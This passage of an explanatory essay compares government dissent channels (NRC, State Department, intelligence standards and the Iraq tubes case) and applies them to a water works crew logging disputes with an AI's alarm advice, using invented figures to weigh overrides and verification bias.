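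1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first. The employee then files a form describing the agency's position, the objection, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course.
2. A programme manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, reviews it. The employee can nominate candidates, and one of them normally joins. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
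4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports to the director responsible for the disputed position.
5. The director, who doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, replies in writing with reasons. An employee can then appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in all. The agency revised the process in March 2026, and the target for a decision is now 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff rank each case by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and free the reviewers from other work.

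The agency had good reasons to speed up reviews. Its top manager said that they had been slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also warned against reviews that take disproportionate effort. But ranking cases by safety can prejudge the dispute. If an employee argues that the agency has underestimated a danger, a screener who shares the agency's view may give the case little time. Two trials of the new process took an average of 7.5 business days, but both concerned draft documents, for which reviews had historically taken 59 days rather than 135. The trials also did not measure whether the reviewers reached the right answer.

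The 2023 directive prohibits reprisals, lets employees prepare their case during working hours, and forbids managers from holding their dissent against them in appraisals. The agency doesn't accept anonymous filings under this process, but employees can file through a manager who keeps their name confidential. A freedom of information request might still reveal the name. Dissenters must still carry out the work that follows from the decision. The agency keeps closed case files for 30 years.

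### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of disputes over the Vietnam War. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the department issued its first instructions for dissenting messages in November 1971. The chair of a forum of younger officers objected that nothing required the department to act on such messages. The forum wanted an office that would pass each dissent to senior officials and respond to its recommendations. The department gave this job to its Policy Planning Staff when it formally created the channel in April 1972.

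The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a section of its manual, opened the department's channel for internal dissent to all employees who were US citizens. The Policy Planning Staff generally sends messages to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials. It has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). These details may be out of date, because in April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the manual's section on the Policy Planning Staff as under review. The department still mentions an internal dissent channel in its manual and exempts such messages from its review of employees' public statements.

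A reply doesn't guarantee that anyone with power over the policy has thought about the objection. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, written about 13 years after the channel began, quotes a veteran official who admitted not reading embassy cables when busy. In this official's experience, a memo that required a policymaker to tick "yes" or "no" had more effect. The technician should likewise end a dissent with a specific request, such as "Require a hand sample whenever an alarm follows a cleaning."

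The State Department promises Dissent Channel users confidentiality and freedom from retaliation, but those promises depend on somebody being able to enforce them. In *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*, Heckman (2026) reports that the Trump administration has limited the board's power to challenge removals and other adverse personnel decisions. The change could leave people who use the channel with less protection if a manager punishes them, though it isn't aimed specifically at them.

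### Intelligence standards and the aluminium tubes

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for what US intelligence analysts write, but it gives individuals no right to file a dissent. Its 2015 version requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements, such as those between two agencies. Analysts who think a report breaks the standards can raise their concern with a person or office that each agency must designate, though the directive sets no deadline for a reply. Protection from retaliation comes mainly from separate whistleblower rules, which are better suited to reports of wrongdoing than to differences of judgement.

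The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq shows how a dissent can appear in the right document and still have little effect. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed centrifuge experts, thought the tubes probably weren't for the nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and considered artillery rockets a much more likely use. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that rockets best explained the tubes and found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme.

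The Energy Department's dissent and a separate statement by the State Department's bureau both appeared in the key judgements near the front, not in footnotes. The bureau also had a longer statement on the tubes in an annex.

But the Energy Department still agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. This made its objection look like a technical detail, although most agencies were treating the tubes as compelling evidence for that conclusion. The phrase "most agencies" also indicated how many agencies held each view, but not which ones knew most about centrifuges. The public version, released the same month, said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, and did not name their agencies.

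Readers had little time or incentive to look further. Congress voted to authorise the war about ten days after receiving the estimate, and the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary. Senior officials had already committed themselves publicly. In September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". A more prominent dissent might not have changed the decision to go to war.

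A written dissent should explain how much the main conclusion depends on the disputed point. If it notes only that a probe may be unreliable, a manager can easily overlook the objection. Adding that nothing else suggests a spill shows why the objection matters. If other sensors also suggest a spill, the dissent should include that too.

### How often people use these channels

Staff use the nuclear regulator's two procedures at most about ten times a year, according to Nuclear News, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the Dissent Channel's retired files. The department received almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. NASA's rules and Directive 203 don't require anyone to publish such counts.

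As with stop-work authority, low use of a dissent channel is hard to interpret. Colleagues may be settling most disagreements informally, or they may not trust the channel. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees bypassed the usual steps and published a letter of dissent against cuts and other changes. *Flying* reports they also complained that fear was silencing staff.

Even less is known about whether dissents change decisions. POGO found few public success stories. Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, say dissents do influence policy, sometimes years later, but they don't estimate how often. Most messages aren't public, so outsiders can't easily check. The nuclear regulator releases some case files, but the choice depends partly on the dissenter's wishes and a review by managers, so the released files may not be typical.

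Even a documented case may not show whether dissent changed a decision. An employee recently objected to part of a plan to change how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) screens inspection findings. NRC staff considered the objection while preparing their proposal, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the proposed changes. The objection may have failed, or the staff may already have adjusted the proposal to meet it. To measure a dissent channel's effect, an agency would have to record what it planned to do before each dissent, what it did afterwards, and which side turned out to be right.

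### A record for disputed AI advice

A small team can keep a simpler record. The works might log the night of the alarm like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | 2:00 a.m.: close the intake. Stated confidence 92%. Software version 4.2. |
| Information the AI lacked | The cleaning log |
| Each member's judgement before discussion | Chance of a spill: supervisor 60%, operator 70%, technician 20% |
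| Reasons | Supervisor and operator: the readings resemble a spill. Technician: cleaned the river probe at 10 p.m. |
| Decision | The supervisor delays closing until 2:20 so that the technician can take a hand sample. |
| Outcome | The hand sample is clean at 2:16. The laboratory confirms this two days later. |

A change in the software version shows when to start a new record of the AI's accuracy. Members can copy in the judgements they wrote down privately before talking, because if they reconstruct them the next day, they will tend to remember being closer to the truth than they were. Over time, these entries also provide the track records needed for weighted voting.

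The outcome is the easiest entry to leave blank, so the crew should name someone to fill it in by a set date. The crew should also keep a one-line record of advice that nobody disputes, because a log of disputes alone can't show how accurate the AI is overall.

If the technician still disagrees after the shift, the record can go to an engineer outside the crew. The works could adopt NASA's joint statement of facts and the State Department's two-day deadline for acknowledging a dissent. A crew can't wait months for an answer, since the next cleaning may be a week away. If the engineer finds a recurring fault, every site that uses the software should hear about it.

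### Working out whether overrides help

Suppose the works has logged 100 disputed alarms and tested the river after each one. These numbers are invented:

| What the crew did | Spill | No spill |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the intake despite an objection | 24 | 36 |
| Left it open because someone had just serviced a sensor | 1 | 19 |
| Left it open because there had been many false alarms lately | 9 | 11 |

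The crew overrode the AI 40 times. Thirty of those overrides were correct and prevented needless closures, but the other ten let in spills. Because a spill is ten times as harmful as a needless closure, the overrides did more harm than good.

The recorded reasons show that the damage came from overrides by a crew tired of false alarms. These prevented 11 needless closures but let in nine spills. Counting each spill as ten needless closures, that is a net loss of 79 closures. Overrides after servicing prevented 19 needless closures and let in one spill, a net gain of nine. The works should stop overriding alarms out of frustration with false ones. It could keep overriding them after servicing, but the evidence for that is thin. One more spill among those 20 alarms would have turned the gain into a small loss. The true share of spills among such alarms could plausibly be anywhere from almost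 zero to 25%, and the works should close the intake if it is above 9%.

The top row covers the 60 nights when the crew followed the AI over an objection. There was a spill on 24 of them (40%), far above the threshold, so closing the intake was the better choice on average.

### When rejected advice leaves no outcome

The works can test the river whatever the crew decides, but other teams, such as child-welfare offices, may learn whether advice was right only if they act on it. Judging the advice by those cases alone can misstate how accurate it is, an error statisticians call verification bias.

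Suppose the AI also recommends opening up pumps it flags as faulty, and the crew disputes 100 of these recommendations. The crew inspects 50 of the pumps, finds faults in 20, and leaves the other 50 running. Two of those break down within a month. If the crew assumes that the other 48 were sound, it will conclude that it was right to reject the advice 96% of the time.

But a faulty pump can run for months. Suppose the crew had picked ten of the 50 pumps at random and inspected them anyway, and three had been faulty. That would suggest about

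50 × (3 / 10) = 15

faulty pumps among the 50, so the crew would have been right to reject the advice only about 70% of the time. Ten inspections give a very rough estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from about three to 33. They would still show that 96% was probably too flattering.

The crew has to choose at random which cases to check. If it inspects only the pumps that worry it most, it will probably find a higher rate of faults than exists among the rest. Random checks also make sense only where a check is inexpensive and safe. A crew should not leave an intake open at random to see whether a spill arrives, but it can test the river on randomly chosen nights when it has ignored an alarm.

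Acting on advice can also make it hard to tell whether the advice was right. If the crew replaces a pump that the AI predicts will fail, the old pump can no longer break down in use, and the warning may look like a false alarm. Someone should examine the old pump before scrapping it. Otherwise the crew could record correct warnings as mistakes and ignore the next one.
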